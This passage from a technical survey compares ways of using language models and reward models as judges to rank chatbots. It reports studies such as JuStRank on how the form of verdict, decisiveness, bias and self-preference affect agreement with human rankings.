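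The paper doesn't explain why comparisons hurt Qwen and GPT-4o mini. The reason may be the same as for the random Arena prompts. On easy questions, a judge that has to pick a winner may fall back on length or style, while direct scoring lets it give both answers a high score. This would also explain why comparisons do more harm on AlpacaEval than on the harder Arena-Hard questions.

The ban on explanations probably matters too. In Zero-shot Benchmarking, Llama 3.3 70B wrote an explanation with each score, and its averaged scores ranked systems at least as well as its comparisons did. That study used a slightly newer model, a different scale and different questions, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. But the results suggest that Llama's direct scores did poorly in 2024 because of the prompt as well as the model.

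Some newer weak judges have the same problem with direct scores. *RankJudge* paired good conversations with flawed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the good ones more than 4 points higher on average, while the three weakest judges scored them less than 1 point higher.

Stronger judges also lose information when they score answers one at a time. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 values and gave both answers the same score in 60% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the two answers directly, it called only 4% of the pairs ties. Where its scores were tied but the reference scores differed, its direct comparisons picked the better answer 79% of the time.

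These ties matter most when choosing the best answer to a single prompt, the task Landesberg studied. A tie on one question does little harm to a ranking if the two systems' scores differ on enough others. Gao and colleagues' probability weighting also avoids most exact ties.

### Comparisons cost more

Comparing every pair of the 18 systems on Arena-Hard in both orders takes 153,000 verdicts, while direct scoring takes 9,000. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested pairwise comparison with only as many verdicts as direct scoring uses. Some open judges still did better with comparisons, while the strong judges did slightly better with direct scores. For a fixed number of comparisons, spreading them over many questions worked better than comparing many pairs of systems on few questions, as one would expect if verdicts on the same question partly repeat each other.

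Using an anchor also reduces the number of verdicts needed. With the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the anchor on Arena-Hard, GPT-4o's rho is 0.953, slightly above its 0.944 for all pairs. Rho falls for weaker judges, from 0.934 to 0.899 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.841 to 0.721 for Qwen.

### Agreement on closely matched systems

A judge can have a high rho over 18 systems and still rank similar ones poorly, because most of the pairs are easy to order. Gao and colleagues therefore recalculated Kendall's tau using only pairs whose Arena ratings differ by at most a chosen number of points, *u*. They also left out pairs whose 95% confidence intervals overlap in the human ranking, so that a judge wouldn't be penalized for disagreeing with an order that is uncertain from the votes.

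Almost every benchmark's tau falls sharply as *u* gets smaller. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval, tau drops by about 0.25 for systems within about 40 points of each other. That is equivalent to pairwise accuracy falling from about 87% to 75%. If Arena's scale follows the chess convention, a 40-point lead means the better system wins about 56% of votes.

Random error alone would probably not cause so large a drop. If GPT-4o reversed a fifth of people's preferences at random, then with 805 independent questions it would still order two systems 40 points apart correctly about 97% of the time, and two systems 20 points apart about 84% of the time. Bias towards some systems, or a difference between AlpacaEval's questions and voters' prompts, would account for the rest. However, the smallest values of *u* leave very few pairs. Keeping 5% of the pairs leaves about eight, so one reversal changes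 tau by 0.25.

Developers usually need to compare systems that are even more alike, such as two versions of one model with different training. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Progress Illusion* that the usual checks of AI judges are therefore too easy. More than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation, a common way of training chatbots, reported results only on AlpacaEval, and the typical improvement was about two points.

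The researchers recalculated tau for pairs of systems whose scores differed by no more than the improvement papers typically report on each benchmark. That improvement is half a point on MT-Bench and two points on the others.

| Benchmark | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.869 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.319 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 |
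| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.349 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.384 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.076 |

On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, pairwise accuracy falls from 93% to 60%, so a two-point gain is weak evidence that people would prefer the new model. Even at a margin of ten points, tau is only 0.730.

These figures look worse than Gao and colleagues' partly because *The Progress Illusion* selects pairs by the gap in the benchmark's own score, not in the Arena rating. The judge barely distinguished the models in a pair with a small benchmark gap, so near-random results are expected even if voters see a clear difference. The calculation also keeps pairs whose human order is uncertain. The drop is not limited to benchmarks where a judge compares free-form answers, since tau falls just as steeply on MixEval, which uses questions with known answers. The test still fits the developer's question, because a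 developer knows the benchmark score but not the human ranking.

WildBench, a set of 1,024 questions from real users, seems to do better because it averages results against three anchors, but there are too few close pairs to show that three anchors help. For pairs of systems less than two points apart, its combined score has a tau of 0.455, while each anchor alone gives 0 or less. The published scores of the 21 systems contain only 11 such pairs, and the combined score orders eight of them correctly. When Xu and colleagues gave AlpacaEval several anchors without increasing the number of verdicts, they found no consistent improvement.

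The strength of the anchor seems to matter, but the two studies differ on how. Gao and colleagues tried each of their 18 systems as the anchor and found that agreement tended to be higher with weaker ones. *The Progress Illusion* tested 20 anchors on AlpacaEval, including some much weaker models. Anchors in the weakest quarter of the range gave an average tau of 0.70, and those in the other quarters gave 0.74 to 0.75. The best anchor was Yi 34B, a mid-strength model, and the worst was ChatGLM2 6B, the weakest of all. Both results are consistent with a mid-strength anchor working best, because nearly every system beats a very weak anchor and loses to a very strong one.

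### Accuracy on single answers is an uncertain guide

A benchmark maker could choose a judge by its item-level accuracy, which can be measured without ranking systems. To test this shortcut, Gao and colleagues ranked the 12 judges by accuracy on each of four sets of single human preferences. They compared these rankings with a ranking of the judges by how well each one's ranking of systems agreed with people's. The correlations were 0.70 to 0.81 on AlpacaEval and 0.84 to 0.92 on Arena-Hard.

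The judges range from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 7B, and almost any test would separate models that far apart. For a benchmark maker choosing among the better judges, item-level accuracy is therefore less useful than those correlations suggest.

One of the four sets, AlpacaFarm, records which of 22 systems wrote each answer, so the researchers could calculate both kinds of agreement from the same answers and human preferences. The orders of judges by the two kinds of agreement still had a correlation of only 0.81. But the order by ranking agreement on AlpacaFarm had a correlation of 0.96 with those on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, even though the questions and systems were different. A small ranking test with known human results therefore seems a better way to choose a judge than a large test on single answers.

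Brocai and Becker (2026) offer an explanation in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. Item-level accuracy counts every error equally, but in a Bradley-Terry model an error matters more when the two items differ more in strength. A wrong verdict changes little when the items are equally good, since either verdict is plausible, but it strongly contradicts the true order when one item is far better.

They simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of comparisons and differed only in where their errors fell. Judges that erred mostly on pairs far apart in quality produced much worse rankings. Real judges showed a similar pattern on 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by readability. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict in only 22% of cases when the two texts swapped places, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, yet their rank correlations with the teachers were almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.69.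 Gemma's inconsistent verdicts were mostly on close pairs. This test ranked texts rather than language models, and Brocai and Becker expect errors on close pairs to matter more as the leading models become more alike.

Item-level agreement better predicts ranking agreement in a test with current judges. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five closed judges compare answers from 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine systems. They measured item-level agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

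| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 |

Judges that agree more with single votes also agree more with the voters' ranking of systems. Even the best judge agrees only modestly with single votes, yet it puts 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the voters' order. Five judges are too few to overturn the result from AlpacaFarm, and much of the pattern comes from GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Both measures also come from the same battles, whereas someone consulting a published test of judges relies on results from other people's questions and systems.

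The two larger Claude models agreed less with voters than the cheaper Haiku did, both on single answers and in the ranking. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may put more weight on correctness and less on presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this. For these newer judges, greater general ability did not bring closer agreement with voters, whereas the most capable judges in Gao and colleagues' study were also among the best at reproducing the human ranking.

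## JuStRank: large models, small models and reward models as rankers

Gao and colleagues tested twelve judges on only 18 systems, and none of the judges was a reward model. Gera and colleagues tested 48 judges, eight of them reward models, on 63 systems. The best judges with 8 billion parameters ranked systems about as well as a model fifty times larger. The form of the verdict mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

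### The best result for each judge

Ten language models judged the answers to the 500 Arena-Hard questions in four ways: a score from 0 to 100, one of five labels, a yes-or-no verdict, and a comparison with an anchor. Each combination of model and method counts as a separate judge, which gives 40 judges, and eight reward models bring the total to 48. Each judge gave one verdict on each of the 31,500 answers, for a total of about 1.5 million verdicts. The researchers then turned each judge's verdicts into rankings using four methods: mean, median, win rate and a Bradley-Terry fit.

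The human ranking comes from about 300,000 Chatbot Arena votes on hard English prompts. It covers 59 of the systems, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to Gemma 2B. These form 1,711 pairs, so a judge whose Kendall's tau is 0.01 higher orders eight or nine more pairs the way people do. The table gives the ten best judges, each with its most successful combination of verdict and rule.

| Judge | Form of verdict | Rule | Kendall's tau |
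|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | five labels | win rate | 0.827 |
| URM 8B | reward model | mean | 0.823 |
| GPT-4o | anchor | mean | 0.822 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0–100 score | mean | 0.812 |
| Mistral Large | five labels | Bradley-Terry | 0.811 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0–100 score | win rate | 0.807 |
| ArmoRM 8B | reward model | mean | 0.800 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0–100 score | win rate | 0.798 |
| Skywork 8B | reward model | mean | 0.786 |
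| Llama 3.1 8B | yes or no | mean | 0.778 |

These figures make every judge look better than it would in ordinary use, because the researchers picked the best combination after seeing the human ranking. A language model had 13 chances to do well, while a reward model had only four. The language model would have had 16, but the median works only with the yes-or-no verdicts, because with coarser scores too many systems share the same median.

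Picking the best result also narrows the gaps between judges. Qwen2.5 72B leads Llama 3.1 8B by 42 pairs in the table, but by 69 pairs on average over all 13 combinations. Qwen's worst combination (0.732) is below Llama's best.

### The same judges under one rule

A fairer comparison uses the same rule and the same form of verdict for every judge. The next table gives tau for the ten language models, always with a Bradley-Terry fit.

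| Judge | Access | 0–100 score | Five labels | Yes or no | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | open | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.777 | 0.794 |
| Mistral Large | open | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.369 | 0.725 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open | 0.805 | 0.787 | 0.672 | 0.730 |
| GPT-4o mini | closed | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 0.798 | 0.722 | 0.765 | 0.688 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | open | 0.776 | 0.738 | 0.702 | 0.641 |
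| GPT-4o | closed | 0.774 | 0.773 | 0.700 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 70B | open | 0.749 | 0.698 | 0.663 | 0.633 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 0.668 | 0.723 | 0.741 | 0.677 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | open | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.427 | 0.655 |
| **Average** | | 0.765 | 0.746 | 0.657 | 0.701 |

Among the three Llama 3.1 judges, going from 8B to 70B with 0–100 scores corrects about 111 pairs, and going on to 405B corrects only six more. Zero-shot Benchmarking likewise found no consistent gain above 32B. But the effect of size depends on the form of verdict. With five labels, the 8B and 70B judges tie and the 405B judge is well ahead. With yes-or-no verdicts, the 405B judge is the worst of the three.

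Size predicts a judge's agreement with people's ranking less well across model families than within one. Qwen2.5 72B beats Llama 3.1 405B in every column. Llama 3.1 70B beats Llama 3 70B, the previous version of the same size, by 42 pairs when both give 0–100 scores.

Open judges did at least as well as closed ones. In the column for 0–100 scores, the top three judges are open, though GPT-4o mini is only nine pairs behind the leader. GPT-4o is seventh in that column and first in the anchor column. If each judge uses its best combination, Qwen leads GPT-4o by about four pairs, which is too few to matter. The study included only two closed judges, both from OpenAI, so it can't support a general claim about closed models.

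### Why the form of verdict mattered so much

Gera and colleagues measured the influence of each choice with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a result among its causes. The effect size, measured by partial eta squared on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.81 for the model, 0.51 for the form of verdict and 0.02 for the aggregation rule. These figures don't add up to 1 because each leaves out the variation that the other factors explain.

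The interaction between model and form of verdict had an effect size of 0.78, larger than the effect of form alone, so the best form depends heavily on the judge. With anchor comparisons instead of 0–100 scores, GPT-4o gains 30 pairs and GPT-4o mini loses 124. The significance tests behind these figures are probably too optimistic, because they treat rankings that different rules produce from the same verdicts as separate results.

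The aggregation rule has little effect on average, but Mistral Large's yes-or-no verdicts are an exception, with a tau of 0.730 using the mean and 0.369 using a Bradley-Terry fit. The yes-or-no scores in the study tend to lie very close to 0 or 1. If two answers score 0.9999 and 0.9998, the Bradley-Terry fit counts a full win for the first, while the difference barely affects the mean.

On average, direct scores beat anchor comparisons, contrary to the common advice to have judges compare answers. Three features of the anchor test may have put comparisons at a disadvantage:

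- It used a single anchor. Among twelve anchors in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), tau with the human ranking ran from 0.43 to 0.54.
- It asked for five grades of preference, which lowered agreement for most judges in Gao and colleagues' experiments.
- The judge saw each pair in only one order, with the system's answer first. A constant preference for the first answer wouldn't reorder the systems by itself, but a verdict that follows position carries no information about quality.

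The two studies disagree most about Llama 3.1 70B. In Gao and colleagues' study, its direct scores ranked systems poorly and its comparisons ranked them very well. In *JuStRank*, its direct scores do better than its comparisons. Both studies told the judge not to explain its scores, so the lack of an explanation can't fully explain why direct scoring did poorly in the earlier study. The 0–9 scale and the weighting of digits by probability may have contributed. Gao and colleagues may also have used the version of Llama that Meta had not trained to follow instructions, which could have made the scores worse.

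Newer studies mostly favour comparisons, though they measure other things. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) calculated how reliable one judge's system scores can become with unlimited questions. Reliability here means consistency between judges, who can agree with each other and still disagree with people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit was 0.99 for comparisons in both orders and between 0.60 and 0.79 for scores from 0 to 5. With only the six current judges, the limit for scores rose to between 0.80 and 0.93. Anand also found that a system won 8.6 points more often when its answer came first.

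*Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) found that comparisons raised agreement with human ratings of single items by about two points for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a small gain for the extra verdicts.

### Decisive judges

Some judges exaggerate the differences that people see between systems. If people prefer system A to system B 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tends to prefer A more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness. They measure it with win rates for pairs of systems, leaving out ties:

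WR(A, B) = A's wins / (A's wins + B's wins)

They had both human and judge win rates for 968 pairs of systems. For each judge they looked for the value of α that best fits

judge's WR = F(people's WR; α, α)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1. At α = 1 it is a straight line, so the judge's win rates match people's. Above 1 it is S-shaped and pushes win rates towards 0 or 1. Below 1 it pulls them towards a half.

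| People's win rate | α = 0.6 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

GPT-4o with five labels is the most decisive judge, at 5.49, and Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no verdicts is the least decisive, at 0.60. A decisive judge needs fewer questions to separate two systems because it gives the better one a larger lead, which chance is less likely to reverse.

Judges may seem more decisive than people partly because human votes are noisy. Voters' different tastes pull their combined win rates towards 50%, so a judge with one consistent taste would look decisive by comparison. Gera and colleagues suggest that judges may also use shortcuts to recognise answers from strong systems, but they couldn't separate the two causes.

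The treatment of ties probably contributes too. Suppose a judge calls 300 of 500 comparisons ties and picks A in 180 of the other 200. With ties excluded, A's win rate is 90%. If the judge had to choose and split the 300 ties evenly, the win rate would be 66%. The five-label form produces the most ties and the highest values of α, while the reward models produce no ties and all have α values between 1.39 and 2.49.

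### Bias towards particular systems

A judge's bias towards system A is the average difference between its win rates for A and people's:

bias(A) = average over all opponents B of [judge's WR(A, B) − people's WR(A, B)]

By this formula, a decisive judge seems to favour every strong system and disfavour every weak one. Gera and colleagues therefore replace people's win rate with F(people's WR; α, α), the win rate expected from a judge that decisive. If people prefer system A to an opponent 80% of the time and a judge with α = 2 prefers it 95% of the time, the corrected bias for that pair is about 5 points instead of 15. A judge's overall bias, δ, is the standard deviation of its corrected biases over all systems. It ranges from 0.061 to 0.140 across judges, so a system's win rate is typically off by 6 to 14 points.

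Many judges share biases. Most of them strongly favour Athene-70B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 70B, and often rank it first. They disfavour the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is 27th in the human ranking but has a median rank of 38 among the judges. Moving one system down 11 places reverses 11 pairs and lowers tau by only 0.013, but the error would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to use that system.

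Since so many judges agree on these two systems, the cause may be the questions. The voters' prompts differ from the Arena-Hard questions, and Athene-70B may be better at answering the Arena-Hard ones.

Across the 48 judges, tau has a correlation of 0.55 with α and −0.56 with δ. Both figures can be reproduced from the published table. Excluding the two yes-or-no judges that did far worse than the rest makes the correlations slightly stronger, at 0.59 and −0.62. α and δ are almost uncorrelated, so together they account for about 58% of the variation in tau.

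A link between bias and poor ranking is unsurprising, because the researchers measured both against the same human votes. But low bias doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no verdicts has the lowest δ of all but a tau of only 0.741, because its win rates stay so close to a half that even a small bias can reverse the order of two systems. Judges whose win rates are closer to people's don't rank systems much better either. The correlation between tau and the average squared error in win rates is only −0.19, since a judge can exaggerate one system's lead over another and still put them in the right order.

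### Do judges favour themselves?

Gera and colleagues tested for self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own answers, in five language models that were also among the systems being ranked. Over the 20 combinations of model and form of verdict, the bias was positive in ten and statistically significant in four. Three of those four were for Llama 3 70B, which raised its own win rate by 9 to 15 points. Llama 3.1 70B raised its own by 16 points when giving verdicts with five labels, but not with any other form of verdict. The bias averaged less than 2 points over all 20 combinations.

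Some current models show a much clearer bias towards their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight anonymous answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers about 1.7th on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7th. Naming the models reduced the bias by only 0.09 places.

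Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 places is nearly as large as it could be, because the other judges already put its answers at about 2.0 on average. The study has no human ranking yet, because doctors have not finished reviewing the answers. It therefore shows that models disagree with other judges about their own work, but the other judges may be further from people's views.

A judge can also favour other models from its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open families and no judge grading its own answers. It found that comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is misleading. By that measure, Qwen seems biased by 16 points and Yi by none, mainly because Qwen's answers are better. When the study instead compared how much different judges supported the same answers, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points,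 and the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4.

Familiarity may explain part of this. On average, a judge assigned words in its own family's answers about twice the probability it assigned words in other answers. When Awuni and colleagues added this to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

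Han and Kim compared five current judges with human votes on the same answers. Relative to voters, Claude Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's systems over other companies' by 17 points, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured Google's by 19. But Claude Haiku 4.5 disfavoured Anthropic's by 14, and GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's. These biases affect the ranking; for example, voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both placed it fourth.

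Comparing judges on the same company's systems, as Awuni and colleagues did, changes part of this result. Flash-Lite still favours Google's systems 11 points more than judges from other companies do. Opus 5.5's preference for Anthropic's systems shrinks to 3 points, because GPT-6 Luna favoured them far more than any Claude judge did. The 3-point estimate is very uncertain because only two of the judges came from outside Anthropic.

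Other recent results are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by about 3 to 4 points, but Qwen disfavoured its own by 3. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) also found none, but its three judges mark features of imaginary creatures by fixed rules, which probably leave less room for taste. Four systems had a judge from their own family, and all four kept their rank when that judge was left out.

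Self-preference is therefore common, but it varies too much for one standard adjustment to correct. It is safer to leave a judge's own model family out of the ranking, or to use a judge from a family that isn't being ranked.

### What an 8B reward model shows about size

When every judge's ranking comes from a Bradley-Terry fit, the reward model URM 8B agrees best with people's ranking out of the 48 judges. It orders two more pairs of models the way people do than Qwen2.5 72B with five labels does. The other reward models vary widely in how well they agree with people.

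| Reward model | Parameters | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| URM | 8B | 0.819 |
| Skywork | 8B | 0.778 |
| OffsetBias | 8B | 0.765 |
| ArmoRM | 8B | 0.763 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 0.717 |
| InternLM2 | 7B | 0.712 |
| GRM | 3B | 0.711 |
| Eurus | 7B | 0.628 |

Increasing InternLM2 from 7B to 20B corrects only about four pairs. The 3B model does as well as the 7B one, and every 8B model beats the 20B one.

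The most informative comparison is between URM and Llama 3.1 8B, the model it is based on, because the two have essentially the same network and differ mainly in training. When Llama judges by giving 0–100 scores, it orders about 129 fewer pairs correctly than URM. Having it give yes-or-no verdicts instead closes nearly half of that gap, and URM's training on preferences presumably accounts for most of the rest. With 0–100 scores, the 405B model orders 117 more pairs correctly than Llama 3.1 8B.

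Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of a judge's strength when judges differ in training. A large general model may need its size for abilities that ranking doesn't use, such as writing good answers. A reward model only has to predict which answer people would prefer, and Chatbot Arena's votes record the same kind of preference.

These specialised reward models do poorly at judging how well answers follow instructions. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested judges on ranking several answers by this criterion. InternLM2 20B, which had a tau of 0.72 in *JuStRank*, reached only 0.04, barely better than chance, and a newer 8B Skywork model reached 0.13. Averaging over 500 questions makes ranking systems easier than ranking single answers, but it can't explain the whole gap, because a judge that close to chance would need far more questions to rank systems well. These reward models seem to recognise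 generally good answers much better than they check whether an answer meets specific requirements. A small reward model may therefore be a cheap and accurate judge for a chatbot benchmark but a poor one for a benchmark of precise instructions.

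## Open and closed judges compared since late 2025

In the ranking studies of 2024 and early 2025, the best open judges reproduced the human ranking about as well as the best closed ones. Most of those judges are out of date. Only some newer experiments compare a judge's ranking with human votes; researchers more often check how well a judge matches people on single answers, or whether two judges put systems in the same order. These checks are cheaper because they don't need a human ranking, but they don't show directly whether a judge would rank systems as people do.

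Han and Kim used human votes in 2026, but all five of their judges were closed. Another recent test had five open judges rank 22 newer systems. Because the two tests used different systems, we can't tell from them whether open or closed judges do better.

### Fifty-four judges against expert graders

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chipmaker Nvidia, tested 43 open and 11 closed judges on 1,994 answers. Four open models wrote the answers to questions from six datasets, which cover general reading comprehension, technical support, company documents and other areas. Three expert annotators and all the judges compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it wrong, partly right or right.

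The test had two steps. A judge first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score. Correlation ignores constant harshness, however. A judge that gives 0 where people give 0.5, and 0.5 where they give 1, has a perfect correlation with them but never agrees. The second step therefore used Cohen's kappa, which depends on agreement about the scores themselves. The annotators' kappa with one another averaged 0.801, and the researchers measured how far each judge fell from the human average:

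z = (judge's kappa with people − average kappa between people) / standard deviation of the kappas between people

A judge passed if its z was above −1. Of the 27 that passed, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human average, which Han and colleagues call "human-like". The other four agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. All four are open (Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Bagel 34B), but the closed GPT-4.5 has a slightly higher kappa than Bagel.

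Whether open or closed judges look better depends on the limit the researchers set for passing. The table counts the judges that pass at different limits and have a correlation of at least 0.80.

| Lowest z allowed | Open judges that pass | Closed judges that pass |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 26 of 43 (60%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| −1.96 | 24 of 43 (56%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| −1 (the published test) | 22 of 43 (51%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |
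| −0.5 | 13 of 43 (30%) | 5 of 11 (45%) |

The limit is also imprecise, because the standard deviation comes from only three kappas, one for each pair of annotators. The published z values don't quite match the formula, since six judges have a positive z although their kappa is below 0.801. This hardly affects which judges pass, because taking the 27 judges with the highest kappas instead would only swap one open judge for another.

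The first step matters more than the second for a ranking, because a judge that is equally harsh on every system will have a lower kappa but the same ranking agreement. Five of the ten closed judges that passed the first step failed the second, including GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5, compared with 4 of 26 open judges.

The open group also contains many very small models. None of the 14 open judges with fewer than 12 billion parameters passed, while 22 of the 29 larger ones did. Above that size, more parameters did not clearly help. Llama 3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.790, slightly below the 70B version's 0.798. The best open and closed judges were nearly tied, with correlations of 0.880 for Llama 3 70B and 0.874 for GPT-4.5.

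These results are weak evidence about which judge would rank chatbots best. All ten language-model judges in *JuStRank* also appear in *Judge's Verdict*. Their order by kappa has a Spearman correlation of 0.09 with their order by ranking agreement in *JuStRank*, using 0–100 scores and a Bradley-Terry fit. Ordering them by correlation instead of kappa gives 0.20. Llama 3 70B is second of the ten by kappa but eighth in *JuStRank*. Ten judges are too few for a precise estimate, and the tasks differ a lot. Checking an answer against a reference mostly requires careful reading, while a chatbot judge has to decide what a good answer would be.

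### Repeatable scores from local judges

An open judge that runs on the user's own computer can score very consistently, but this is no evidence that its scores are right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two such judges score each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
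| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score minus people's | +23.0 | +9.5 |

The more repeatable judge was further from people's scores. People's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain the judges' low correlations with people. The two judges also agreed with each other (0.531) more than either agreed with people, so a researcher who compared only the judges would have overrated both.

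Tiwari's test was narrow because a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters wrote all the answers. Most of them were probably poor, and correlations tend to be low when quality varies little. In *Judge's Verdict*, where the judges had a reference answer for comparison, the same two models had much higher correlations with people, at 0.778 for Llama and 0.670 for Qwen, the reverse of their order in Tiwari's test. Even within Tiwari's test, the better judge depended on the subject. Llama had a correlation of 0.462 with people on instruction following and 0.026 on mathematics, while Qwen had 0.154 and 0.506.

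*GroupToM-Bench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand group behaviour. It includes a smaller check of AI judges, in which experts and three judges scored the same 100 written answers. The correlation with the experts' scores was 0.76 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Qwen3 Max and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Pro. The order of the three is uncertain because the sample is small: the 95% confidence interval is about 0.66 to 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.56 to 0.77 for Gemini.

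All three judges in *GroupToM-Bench* are closed, even the Qwen model. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models, including all the Qwen2.5 judges in the earlier ranking studies, but it has offered Qwen-Max and Qwen3-Max only through its own service.

### What happens when a benchmark changes its judge

Several benchmark makers in 2026 replaced their judge with another to see whether the ranking would change. Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this in *DR3-Eval* for a benchmark of AI agents that write research reports. They replaced their main judge, GPT-5.1, with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max on six systems. Spearman's rho between the replacements' rankings and GPT-5.1's averaged 0.924. They list the ranks for two of the three replacements.

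| Judge | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | GLM-4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 30B |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM-4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3 235B | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 30B |
| Qwen-Max | GLM-4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3 235B | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 30B |

Xie and colleagues count one swap for each replacement, but Gemini's ranking has two. Gemini's rho is therefore 0.886, while Qwen-Max's is 0.943. Claude Sonnet 4's rho must also be 0.943 for the three to average 0.924, which means its ranking swaps one pair of adjacent models.

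One of Gemini's changes to the ranking moved Gemini 2.5 Pro itself above Claude Sonnet 4. The two were not nearly tied in the benchmark's main results, where GPT-5.1 is the judge and Claude leads by 7 to 9 points. The researchers suspect that judges favour models from their own series. The swap between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B fits that explanation less well. GPT-5.1 ranks GPT-4.1 higher and Qwen-Max ranks Qwen3 235B higher, but Gemini also ranks Qwen3 235B higher, although neither model is from its series. Those two models are only 1 to 2 points apart in the main results, so small differences in judging could have reversed their order.

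A high rho is easy to reach with only six systems that differ this much. In the main results, the best scores over 20 points more than the worst, and there are only 15 pairs to order.

*Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. Its benchmark tests whether a model can recognise a person from a picture, a voice or a description and then answer a question about them. A judge decides whether the answer is correct on 391 of the 750 questions. On the other 359, the person is missing from the material and the model should say so, which a program checks by looking for phrases such as "cannot determine". The researchers replaced their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and compared the rankings of 11 systems.

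| New judge | Rho, all questions | Rho, judged questions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.89 | 0.63 |

The higher figures overstate how robust the ranking is, because nearly half of the score comes from the phrase-matching program and stays the same whichever judge the benchmark uses. On the judged questions, a rho of 0.66 means systems typically moved two or three places. Both new judges kept the same system in first place on the full benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol and the original judge gave the same verdict on 81% to 92% of answers, depending on the system. Agreement on most answers did not preserve the order, because the two judges disagreed more about some systems than others.

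*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on the largest number of systems. It tested 32 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that lets the model use files and tools, on office tasks from a real company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main judge. When other capable judges rescored the work, the strongest and weakest systems kept their places, but the order in the middle changed, especially for visual work such as slides. Judges also used the scale differently, and stronger ones usually gave lower scores, so Zhong and colleagues warn against mixing scores from several judges in one ranking.

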